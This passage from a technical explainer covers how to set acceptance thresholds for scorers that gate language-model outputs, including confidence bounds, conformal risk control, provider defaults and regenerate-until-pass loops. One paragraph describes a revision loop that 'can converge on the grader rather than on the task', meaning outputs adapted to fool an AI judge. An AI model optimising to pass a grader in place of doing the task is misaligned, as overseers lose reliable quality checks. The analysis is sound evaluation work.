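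A team can also set the threshold by limiting the share of bad outputs that pass or the share of all outputs that are rejected. The first method requires examples of bad outputs and doesn't control how many good outputs are rejected. The second requires no labels. If reviewers can read 50 of every 1,000 outputs, the team sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of recent scores and sends the outputs below it to the reviewers. If the generator gets worse and the team keeps resetting the threshold this way, the reviewers still get 50 of every 1,000 outputs and the extra bad ones reach users.

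*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also discusses a "bounded-improvement" model, which sets a ceiling on selective risk and accepts as many outputs as possible without exceeding it. This is close to what a user cares about, but a team can only estimate selective risk from a limited number of labels.

### An upper bound on selective risk

Suppose a gate accepts 200 labelled outputs and one is bad. The observed selective risk is 0.5%, but a gate with a true risk of 2% would do this well fairly often. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore compute an upper confidence bound. If m is the number of accepted outputs and k the number of bad ones among them, the bound b solves

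$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer bad outputs if the true selective risk is b. With δ = 0.05, b is the risk at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time. For one bad output in 200, b is about 2.4%. Over repeated draws of the labelled set, the chance that the true risk exceeds b is at most δ. The labelled outputs must be independent draws from the same distribution as the outputs the gate will later filter.

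When k = 0, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ. To certify a selective risk of 1% with 95% confidence, m has to satisfy 0.99^m ≤ 0.05, so

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, the team needs to label 299 accepted outputs and find no errors. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, it needs about 3,000. Each error found increases the number required.

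| Bad outputs found among those accepted | Accepted outputs needed to certify 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

These figures are minimums, and a gate that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. Even a gate with a true risk of 0.5%, half the ceiling, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 outputs without an error. A team with a gate like that should plan for well over 1,000 labels.

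These counts include only accepted outputs, so getting 299 of them takes about 540 outputs at 55% coverage and about 3,000 at 10% coverage. If the team has already fixed the threshold, it can run the scorer first and pay people to label only the outputs that pass.

### Trying many thresholds on the same labels

The 299 figure assumes one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. In practice, a team wants to try many thresholds and keep the loosest one that passes. Suppose it tries 20, all with a true risk slightly above 1%. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If each were tested on separate data, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 64%. On shared data the results are correlated and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The team would then deploy a threshold whose true risk is above 1%.

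The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. For 10 thresholds, each test can allow only a 0.5% chance of error, and the required number of error-free accepted outputs rises from 299 to 528. For 100 thresholds, it rises to 757. The increase is moderate because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to keep the number of tests small. Their algorithm sorts the labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the risk is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next. Otherwise it tries a stricter one. With 1,000 examples this takes 10 steps, so the algorithm divides δ by 10. They tested it on an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold, about 5,000 to check it, and δ = 0.001. With a target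 risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 2%, it answered 84.7% and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

*Learn then Test* turns the search into a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above the ceiling α. If the gate accepts m labelled outputs and k of them are bad, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer bad outputs when the risk is exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold's risk is no higher than α. The team certifies every threshold whose p-value is still significant after a correction for multiple tests.

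Bonferroni works here too, but fixed-sequence testing usually certifies more thresholds. The team fixes an order in advance, normally from strict thresholds to loose ones, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument no longer holds if the team continues after a failure, because each later unsafe threshold could then pass by chance.

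A very strict threshold accepts few outputs. Fewer than 299 accepted outputs can't certify an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, even if none of them are errors, so a sequence that starts at such a threshold fails at once. The sequence has to start at a threshold that is strict enough to be safe but still accepts several hundred labelled outputs.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled set, every threshold that *Learn then Test* certifies has a true risk of at most α. The team can then pick any of them, such as the one with the highest coverage. It can also test several error rates together and certify only the thresholds that meet the limit on every one. A team that wants at most 1% selective risk and at most 5% false rejects may learn before launch that no threshold qualifies.

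*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that guarantees of this kind hold however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor scorer leads to low coverage or no certified threshold, not to a false certificate. The guarantee depends on the labels, so if annotators miss a fifth of the bad outputs, the certified risk is too low. It applies to the overall mix of requests, not to each kind. It also covers only the first output for each request unless the labelled set includes retries.

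### Conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* limits the chance of deploying a bad threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the average risk, taken over both the labelled set used to choose the threshold and the next output. Some labelled sets can therefore lead to thresholds whose risk exceeds the ceiling, as long as the average does not.

The method works for losses that can't increase when the threshold becomes more cautious. For a gate, one such loss is 1 when the output is bad and the gate accepts it, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled outputs, the method picks the lowest threshold t for which

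$$\frac{\text{false accepts at } t + 1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added 1 counts the next output as if it were a false accept. With α = 1% and 999 labelled outputs, the rule allows up to nine false accepts. The rule needs at least 99 labelled outputs, about a third of the 299 needed above, and with exactly 99 it allows no false accepts.

The requirement is smaller partly because the guarantee is weaker and partly because the loss is defined differently. This loss is the share of all requests whose output is bad but accepted, while selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are bad. In the earlier example where 90% of drafts were bad, selective risk was 67%, but only 18% of all requests ended in a bad accepted draft.

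The same formula can keep the average false reject rate within a chosen limit, α. With 999 labelled good outputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and a new good output has a 1% chance of scoring below it. With only 99, the threshold is the lowest score. The average false reject rate is still 1%, but about one labelled set in seven will produce a threshold that rejects more than 2% of good outputs.

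An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows how much single runs can vary. The task was to mark gut polyps in medical images while missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, with 1,000 labelled images in each, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Because the average was so close to the limit, a large minority of individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

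Selective risk doesn't meet the method's condition, because raising the threshold can increase it. Suppose a gate accepts three outputs, a bad one with a score of 0.9 and good ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only the bad output, which increases the selective risk from 1/3 to 1. The 2022 paper proves that for losses like this the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

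*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways to make a non-monotone loss monotone. Replacing each example's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold preserves the guarantee but makes the gate very cautious. Applying the same operation to the average risk curve makes the gate less cautious, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

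Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes a different approach, based on stability. The question is how far the chosen threshold would move if one labelled example were missing. If K is the largest such move, counted in positions in the sorted list of scores, then selective risk averages at most

$$\alpha+\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

With a scorer that ranks outputs reasonably well, K tends to be small. Angelopoulos tested this on an image classifier with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated excess risk was 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and just above it with one. Learn then Test, run with δ = 10%, was more conservative, and its coverage varied more between runs. The correction estimates the excess risk by resampling the labelled data, but Angelopoulos leaves proving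 that this estimate is reliable for future work.

### Two 2026 methods for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies confidence bounds to question answering. Its score is semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. The paper compares the exact binomial bound above (the Clopper–Pearson bound) with Hoeffding's simpler formula, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed error rate. The choice matters a lot at low risks. To certify an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence with no observed errors, Hoeffding's formula needs about 15,000 accepted outputs, while the exact bound needs 299.

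They tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets. They split the data in half 100 times, calibrating and testing once per split. The results below are for TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, with a 10% ceiling.

| | Exact bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among accepted answers, range over seven models | 8.6–9.2% | 6.4–7.9% |
| Coverage, range over seven models | 52–100% | 38–97% |

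At a 5% ceiling, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound yielded one in every split for four models, but in only one of 100 splits for Vicuna-7B, the weakest case.

A threshold is less trustworthy when calibration rarely finds one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, calibration found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% error ceiling in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error in those 14 was 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how often calibration produces an unsafe threshold across all calibrations, including those that produce no threshold. But if a team keeps drawing new labelled sets until one passes, the threshold it accepts is more likely to have passed by chance.

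The proof also doesn't cover the algorithm as Dong and Shinnou ran it. Their theorem requires a fixed list of K thresholds and a bound at δ/K for each. The algorithm instead tries every observed score as a threshold, tests each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest that passes. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and the algorithm continues. If it did stop, it would do so immediately, because its first threshold accepts only one answer, which is too few to pass. The measured error rates were mostly below target, so the procedure may be adequate for these datasets, but it lacks the guarantee in the paper's title.

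Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a similar shortcut can fail. Wang's earlier method picked the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one was at most α (the risk ceiling) times the number of acceptances. The 2026 paper gives a distribution for which this rule, with 25 labelled examples and a 20% ceiling, has an exact selective risk of 20.8%. The excess is small, but it proves that passing the check on the labelled data doesn't guarantee a risk below the ceiling.

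Their replacement uses one labelled set to pick up to 20 candidate thresholds and another to certify a strict one, the anchor, whose risk is comfortably below the ceiling. It may then use a final labelled set to loosen the threshold, but only past a limited number of further scores. In the less cautious of the two versions, that number is small enough that the anchor's safety margin would keep the risk within the ceiling even if every newly accepted answer were wrong.

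With a 20% ceiling, this version gave the following results for the model Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| | Coverage, CommonsenseQA | Selective risk | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 67.3% | 5.4% | 37.2% | 9.9% |
| Anchor plus loosening | 77.5% | 7.8% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Earlier method, no valid guarantee | 99.96% | 16.0% | 63.8% | 20.2% |

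The new method stays within the permitted risk, but it uses less than half of it on CommonsenseQA and about half on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, the gate could have accepted almost every answer and still kept the risk under 20%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the new method accepted only 0.4% of answers.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the particular threshold that a team deploys. With 95% confidence over the labels used for the anchor, it limits selective risk to at most 20% on average over the final labelled set and new questions. *Learn then Test*, the older method, does provide a guarantee for the deployed threshold, and Wang and colleagues report that it gave higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons. On current evidence, it therefore looks like the better choice for a gate with a single threshold.

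### Defaults and advice from providers

Many teams have no labelled outputs when they launch, so they start from a number in the documentation. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* calls a grounding threshold of 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for conversational and reasoning uses on the newer of its two service tiers. AWS allows thresholds from 0 to 0.99 and excludes 1 because it would block everything. The same response can get different scores on the two tiers, so AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching tiers. The page gives no error rates for 0.7 or any other value.

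Other AWS pages are no more specific about how to choose a threshold. One recommends using AWS's grounding check with higher thresholds for safety-critical applications and lower ones for creative tasks, but gives no numbers. The tutorial *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* sets the threshold at 0.85 and demonstrates it on a response that scores 0.01, which almost any threshold would have blocked.

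OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, part of the documentation for its guardrails library, also recommends starting at 0.7. It suggests 0.8 to 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and 0.6 to catch subtler errors. However, OpenAI's score is the checker's confidence that a response contains a hallucination, so 0.7 corresponds to a quality threshold of 0.3. If both scores were true probabilities, Chow's rule would give the AWS threshold when a bad answer does 3.3 times as much harm as a rejection, and OpenAI's when it does 1.4 times as much. Neither company presents its number as a judgement about relative harm.

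OpenAI publishes a benchmark of 300 statements about the financial filings of three companies. Half of the statements are false or unsupported. The default checking model, GPT-4.1-mini, had an AUROC of 0.876. At a setting that caught 95% of the bad statements, 78.9% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about a quarter of the good statements. If only 5% of statements were bad, as might be the case in a real product, about one flag in six would be correct. The published results don't include the threshold used for these figures or the model's performance at 0.7.

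The benchmark also gives some reason to doubt the tuning advice. For the larger GPT-4.1, precision was 78.5% at each of the settings required to catch 80%, 90% and 95% of bad statements. This suggests that the scores cluster at a few values, like the stated confidence numbers in Chegini and colleagues' tests, so moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 may change nothing or a great deal. The library also treats a malformed reply from the checking model as a confidence of zero, so the gate accepts the output.

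OpenAI's example configuration for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards also uses 0.7, although that is a different task with different errors. Fiddler, which sells AI monitoring tools, rescaled its safety scores so that 0.5 is the default threshold for all 11 categories, from "illegal" to "roleplaying". A single threshold is easier to remember, but error rates may still differ between categories. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *openai moderation guardrail*, shows how to block borderline content by lowering the threshold on OpenAI's moderation scores, with 0.1 as its example.

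None of these sources gives a false accept or false reject rate at the threshold it recommends. Providers can't know each customer's base rate or costs, so no default could suit everyone, but they could publish the default's error rates on a named dataset. Some provide tools for customers to measure these rates themselves. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, for example, computes precision, recall and ROC curves from a customer's own labelled examples, so the customer can set a threshold using a cost calculation or a budget instead of accepting the default.

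### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the team needs to know | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The cost ratio r/L, and accurate probabilities near the threshold | Both error rates, since neither has a ceiling |
| False-reject budget | Scores of outputs known to be good | False accepts and selective risk |
| Ceiling on all rejections | Recent scores, without labels | Both error rates |
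| Confidence bound or *Learn then Test*, applied to selective risk | Several hundred accepted, labelled outputs, or more | False rejects and coverage |
| Conformal risk control, applied to false accepts | At least 99 labelled outputs for a 1% ceiling | False rejects, selective risk, and the risk of the particular threshold deployed |
| Provider's default | Nothing | Both error rates |

A team can combine several of these methods. *Learn then Test* allows any choice among the thresholds it certifies, so a team can first rule out thresholds whose selective risk is too high, then use rough cost estimates to pick the least expensive of the rest. Errors in those estimates waste money or good outputs, but they don't invalidate the limit on selective risk.

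## Regenerating until an output passes

When an output fails, many systems generate and score new ones for the same request until one passes or they reach a limit. Each attempt is another chance for either a good or a bad output to pass, so how often users get a good answer depends on both the number of attempts and the gate's error rates.

### The chance of ending with a good output

For a single prompt, let p be the chance that one output is good. Let t be the chance that the gate accepts a good output (the true accept rate, not the threshold as before) and f the chance that it accepts a bad one (the false accept rate). An attempt produces a good output that passes with probability a = tp, and a bad output that passes with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an attempt passes at all is

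$$s = a + f(1-p)$$

If attempts are independent, the chance that the gate rejects the first k − 1 outputs and then accepts a good one is (1 − s)^(k−1) a. Adding this up over at most N attempts gives the chance of returning a good output:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that some output passes within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of passing outputs that are good. It doesn't depend on N, so the success rate can't exceed it however many attempts are allowed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that generates N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass. Without a limit on attempts, the loop takes 1/s attempts on average.

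The table applies the formula to the gate from the earlier examples, which passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones.

| Result for the user | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3: good output | 27% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| p = 0.3: bad output | 14% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| p = 0.3: nothing passes | 59% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| p = 0.02: good output | 2% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
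| p = 0.02: bad output | 20% | 47% | 83% | 92% |
| p = 0.02: nothing passes | 79% | 49% | 9% | 0% |

On the prompt with p = 0.3, retrying more than doubles the chance of a good answer, up to a ceiling of 66%. On the harder prompt, the gate accepts a single output 21% of the time and at least one of ten outputs 91% of the time, but only 8% of the outputs it accepts are good. With one attempt, the system would usually refuse this prompt, which is right because the generator almost never answers it well. Allowing ten attempts turns most of those refusals into false accepts, and 83% of users get a bad answer that has passed the check.

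Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same loop and relate its accuracy to t − f, a measure of classifier quality known as Youden's index. In the simplest case, their result rearranges to

$$\frac{a}{s}=p+\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

If the gate passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, an output that passes is no more likely to be good than the generator's first attempt, however many times the system regenerates.

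Retrying is much safer when false accepts are rare. Iyengar shows that a false accept rate of f lowers the success rate after N attempts by at most Nf(1 − p) compared with a gate that has the same true accept rate and no false accepts, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct. With f = 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

### Why later passes are less reliable

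For any one prompt, an output that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be good as one that passes on the first. Across a mix of prompts, later passes are less likely to be good, because the easy prompts pass early and the hard ones need more attempts. Suppose the gate is the same as before, and 90% of prompts are easy, with p = 0.9, while 10% are hard, with p = 0.02.

| Attempt on which an output passes | Share of all requests | Share of these outputs that are good |
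|---|---|---|
| First | 77% | 95% |
| Second | 14% | 87% |
| Third | 3% | 64% |
| Fourth | 1% | 32% |

After three rejections, 92% of the remaining requests are hard. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises coverage from 77% to 99%, but it also raises selective risk from 4.9% to 10.6%. A team that had certified a 5% risk ceiling on first outputs would have more than double that risk after allowing ten attempts, even with the same generator, scorer and threshold.

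Stroebl and colleagues studied regeneration in 2024 with unit tests as the gate. For each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, they generated 200 programs per model and simulated a loop that returned the first program to pass the standard tests. They then checked that program with a larger test suite. Programs that passed on later attempts were more often wrong. They attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, since most were either easy or very hard for a given model.

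They also valued a correct program at 1, an incorrect one that passed at −c, and no passing program at 0. With c = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though the calculation treated generation as free. With a high enough c, the best limit was zero.

The example with easy and hard requests shows how such a limit arises. A passing output is worth having on average if the chance that it's good exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. Outputs that pass on the second attempt are good 87% of the time, but those that pass on the third are good only 64% of the time, so the system should stop after two attempts. If all requests were equally hard, a passing output would be equally likely to be good on every attempt, and the system should either keep trying until something passes or not start at all.

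A weak generator with unlimited attempts may still do worse than a strong one with a single attempt. In Stroebl and colleagues' tests, several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they were given. False accepts rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't identify why. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than the correct ones.

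### What the ROC curve determines

A stricter threshold lowers both t and f, so it raises the ceiling only if f falls proportionally more than t. As calculated earlier, a gate multiplies the odds that an output is good by t/f, so for a given prompt the ceiling depends only on this ratio. On an ROC curve with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical, t/f is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the operating point. As the threshold rises, the operating point moves towards the origin, and t/f approaches the curve's slope at the origin. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this slope sets the limit on accuracy, both for retrying with ever stricter thresholds and for best-of-N ranking with ever more samples. The exception is a scorer whose strictest threshold still accepts some good outputs and no bad ones, for which the limit is 100%.

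The slope has to be very steep to help with hard prompts. At p = 0.02, a ratio of 4.5 gives an accuracy of 8%, a ratio of 50 gives 51%, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 95%. High ratios can also require many attempts. A gate that accepts 10% of good outputs and 0.2% of bad ones has a ratio of 50, but at this p it accepts only about one in 250 attempts on average.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a poor guide to this limit. With many samples, only the part of the curve near the origin matters, and two scorers with the same AUROC can have very different slopes there. AUROC does determine how much a second sample adds for a given p, the probability that a single sample is correct. Dorner and colleagues' formula for best-of-two ranking rearranges to a gain of p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1) over a single sample.

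Early gains from retrying are a poor guide to later ones. A lenient gate operates at the top right of the ROC curve, where the scorer removes only the most obviously bad outputs, while a strict gate operates at the bottom left, where the scorer has to distinguish excellent outputs from convincing mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that any accuracy measurements up to some average number of attempts are consistent both with scorers whose accuracy ends at 0% and with scorers whose accuracy reaches 100%. Accuracy cannot decline if the ROC curve is concave, which means that outputs with higher scores are always at least as likely to be good as outputs with lower ones. Even then, accuracy may stop improving at once or continue rising to 100%.

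They also prove that retrying is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of samples. Suppose p = 0.25 and the scorer is perfect. The loop needs four attempts on average and always returns a correct answer, while best-of-4 has no correct sample to choose from 32% of the time. The loop does better because it stops as soon as an output passes, so it can make more than four attempts when the early ones fail and still average four. The proof requires a concave ROC curve, no limit on attempts, and a threshold chosen for each prompt so that the loop averages N samples. The advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, since the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit.

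Dorner and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH-500 (competition level). Their judges were language models that reasoned about each answer and rated it from 0 to 10, and they averaged five ratings to get the final score. On individual GSM8K questions, with 1,000 sampled answers each, the accuracy of both methods closely matched the predictions from the measured ROC curves. Retrying outperformed ranking even with a small judge whose curve was not quite concave.

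They then ran both full test sets with the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. They used one threshold for all questions and counted a question as wrong if no output passed within 25 attempts. Retrying was again more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but the difference disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples, but accuracy diverged with more. In the single-question tests, the loop often ended after a few attempts even at the highest possible threshold, presumably because the judges gave full marks so often. When that happens, a team can't make the gate stricter, even by allowing more attempts.

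This comparison leaves out how long users wait. The number of attempts varies from request to request, and each retry has to wait for the verdict on the previous attempt. A best-of-N system can generate all its samples in parallel, so users may get an answer sooner even if the system uses more computing time.

### Stricter thresholds need more attempts

With a single attempt, adding a gate can only reduce the number of good answers, because the success formula becomes tp, which is lower than p for any gate that rejects some good outputs. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent wrote patches for 492 issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. One attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues without a gate and 25.1% with a threshold of 0.5, so the gate rejected almost a quarter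 of the correct patches.

This measure counts both rejected patches and wrong patches as failures. The gate might still be worth using with one attempt for a company that would much rather have no patch than a wrong one. Chow's rule takes this kind of preference into account.

Iyengar also built a planning method that uses a small set of labelled outputs to choose between no gate and a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It chose no gate for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On unseen issues, its choices were on average 0.33 percentage points below the best in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.6 points for no gate. The best version of the method allowed for differences in the scorer's leniency between issues. A version that assumed the same error rates for every issue chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts and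 fell 2.4 points short.

With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold that Iyengar tested. This result is compatible with that of Dorner and colleagues, who compared the two methods at equal average numbers of samples. Iyengar instead gave both methods the same N patches. The gate picked at random among those that passed and got no credit if none did, while ranking always submitted a patch, which is an advantage when wrong patches aren't penalized.

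Rho and Lee raise the threshold with the number of attempts for a different reason, which is to keep false accepts from accumulating on hard prompts. Their scorer, trained with the option to reject every answer, gives acceptable outputs a score above zero. To set stricter thresholds, they first generated 150 outputs for each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts on which significantly fewer than 5% scored above zero. Let G(r) be the share of scores on these hard prompts that are at most r. The highest of N independent scores is at most r with probability G(r)^N, so they choose the threshold τ_N that satisfies

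$$G(\tau_N)^N = G(0)$$

This makes the chance that at least one of N outputs passes equal to the chance that a single output would pass at a threshold of zero. Suppose 3% of the outputs on hard prompts score above zero. With the threshold at zero, at least one of 32 outputs passes 62% of the time. To bring this back to 3%, τ_32 has to be high enough that only about one output in 1,050 passes. The calculation uses the scorer's decisions rather than new labels, so it limits how often anything passes on a hard prompt. That approximates the false accept rate only if good outputs on those prompts are very rare.

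In the experiment, false accepts under best-of-N ranking with a threshold of zero rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Generating outputs in up to two batches of 16, with a threshold of 0.60 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second, reduced false accepts to 63. The percentages in the table are calculated from the experiment's counts.

| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, rising thresholds |
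|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 210 | 63 |
| False rejects | 74 | 548 |
| Coverage | 87% | 56% |
| Selective risk | 12% | 5.6% |

False accepts fell by 70%, but selective risk only halved, because the stricter gate also accepted far fewer outputs, rejecting about a third of the good ones. With two batches of 16 and a threshold of zero, the system was 22% faster than best-of-32 but made 225 false accepts, so batching did not cause the drop in errors. The counts in each column add up to 2,000, but Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals.

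The experiment also differs greatly from a real product, since it used film reviews, simulated raters and a generator with only 270 million parameters. It supports the argument that false accepts accumulate with more samples, but the size of the improvement may differ on other tasks.

### Attempts and judges that share mistakes

The success formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average p for all prompts can greatly overstate the chance of success. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. Iyengar found that the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

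Switching to another generator after a rejection may not help much either. Across these problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between the two models improved results by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five points it would have gained if their failures had been independent.

Even when a correct answer is among the samples, the system still has to find it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes learned reward models and finite test suites as proxies that a wrong answer can still pass. With many samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems, but in Iyengar's analysis, a majority vote over its answers was right only about 43% of the time.

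Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces false accepts only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

The next table compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls.

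| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (t) | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Ratio t/f | 1.84 | 1.79 |

With voting, the judges accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The ratio t/f fell slightly, which would lower the ceiling on accuracy. The measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Nine calls reduced false accepts there by a quarter and increased true accepts by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. A team can check which case applies by measuring whether extra votes raise t/f on its own labelled outputs.

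Iyengar's proofs also assume that the outputs for a given prompt are independent of one another, which is doubtful when a generator produces near-duplicates. If the generator keeps repeating the same wrong answer, a scorer that always gives identical text the same score will either accept it the first time or reject it every time. Ten attempts may then give only two or three different chances to pass.

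Many systems deliberately make each attempt depend on the last by telling the generator why its previous output failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model revises the instructions for another and a third model grades each revision. After a rejection, the system returns the grader's feedback to the revising model. It allows three attempts, then restores the last instructions that worked. The feedback can help the model fix real faults, but the paper warns that such a loop "can converge on the grader rather than on the task". In the success formula, f may rise with every attempt, because each revision is better adapted to what the grader accepts. Error rates measured on independent first attempts would then underestimate the number of bad revisions that pass.

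### The threshold as a stopping value

Each attempt takes computing time and keeps the user waiting, so at some point it's better to accept the current output than to try for a better one. In the late 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and may keep the best one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies his solution to language models, treating each output as a box and its score as the prize.

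If the best score so far is v, another attempt costs c and improves on v by max(V − v, 0), where V is the new score. The optimal threshold τ is the score at which the expected improvement equals the cost:

$$E[\max(V-\tau,0)] = c$$

Another attempt is worth its cost on average only when the score is below τ, so the system should accept the first output that scores at least τ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = c. A cost of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.8 and an average of five attempts, while a cost of 0.005 gives a threshold of 0.9 and an average of ten.

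On a harder prompt, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the same cost of 0.02 gives a threshold of only 0.36. The optimal threshold is lower when better outputs are unlikely. Rho and Lee's thresholds, however, are strict enough to reject most outputs on hard prompts. The two approaches differ because Weitzman's rule treats the score as the output's true value, while Rho and Lee assume that a high score on a hard prompt is probably a mistake.

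A developer doesn't know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the outputs generated so far. Because reward scores vary so much between prompts, they compare each score with an estimate of the 99th percentile for the same prompt. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, and it needed 15 to 35% fewer outputs than best-of-N to reach the same quality, as measured by the reward model. A system can use the method to decide when more attempts are no longer worthwhile, but not whether the result is good enough to show, because if every output for a prompt is bad, one that scores at the 99th percentile is bad too.

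*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The system generates three outputs, estimates the mean and variance from their scores, and updates the estimates after each further output. It stops when the expected gain in score is too small to justify generating another output, or after 32 outputs. The results below are averages over three sets of competition mathematics problems, and both methods used the same reward model.

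| Generator | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average outputs, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The savings are large for a loss of about one percentage point or less. But BEACON also always returns its highest-scoring output, and it maximises the reward score minus a penalty for sampling, not correctness. It samples longer when scores vary more, so a noisy scorer would make it generate more outputs in search of high scores that may be errors.

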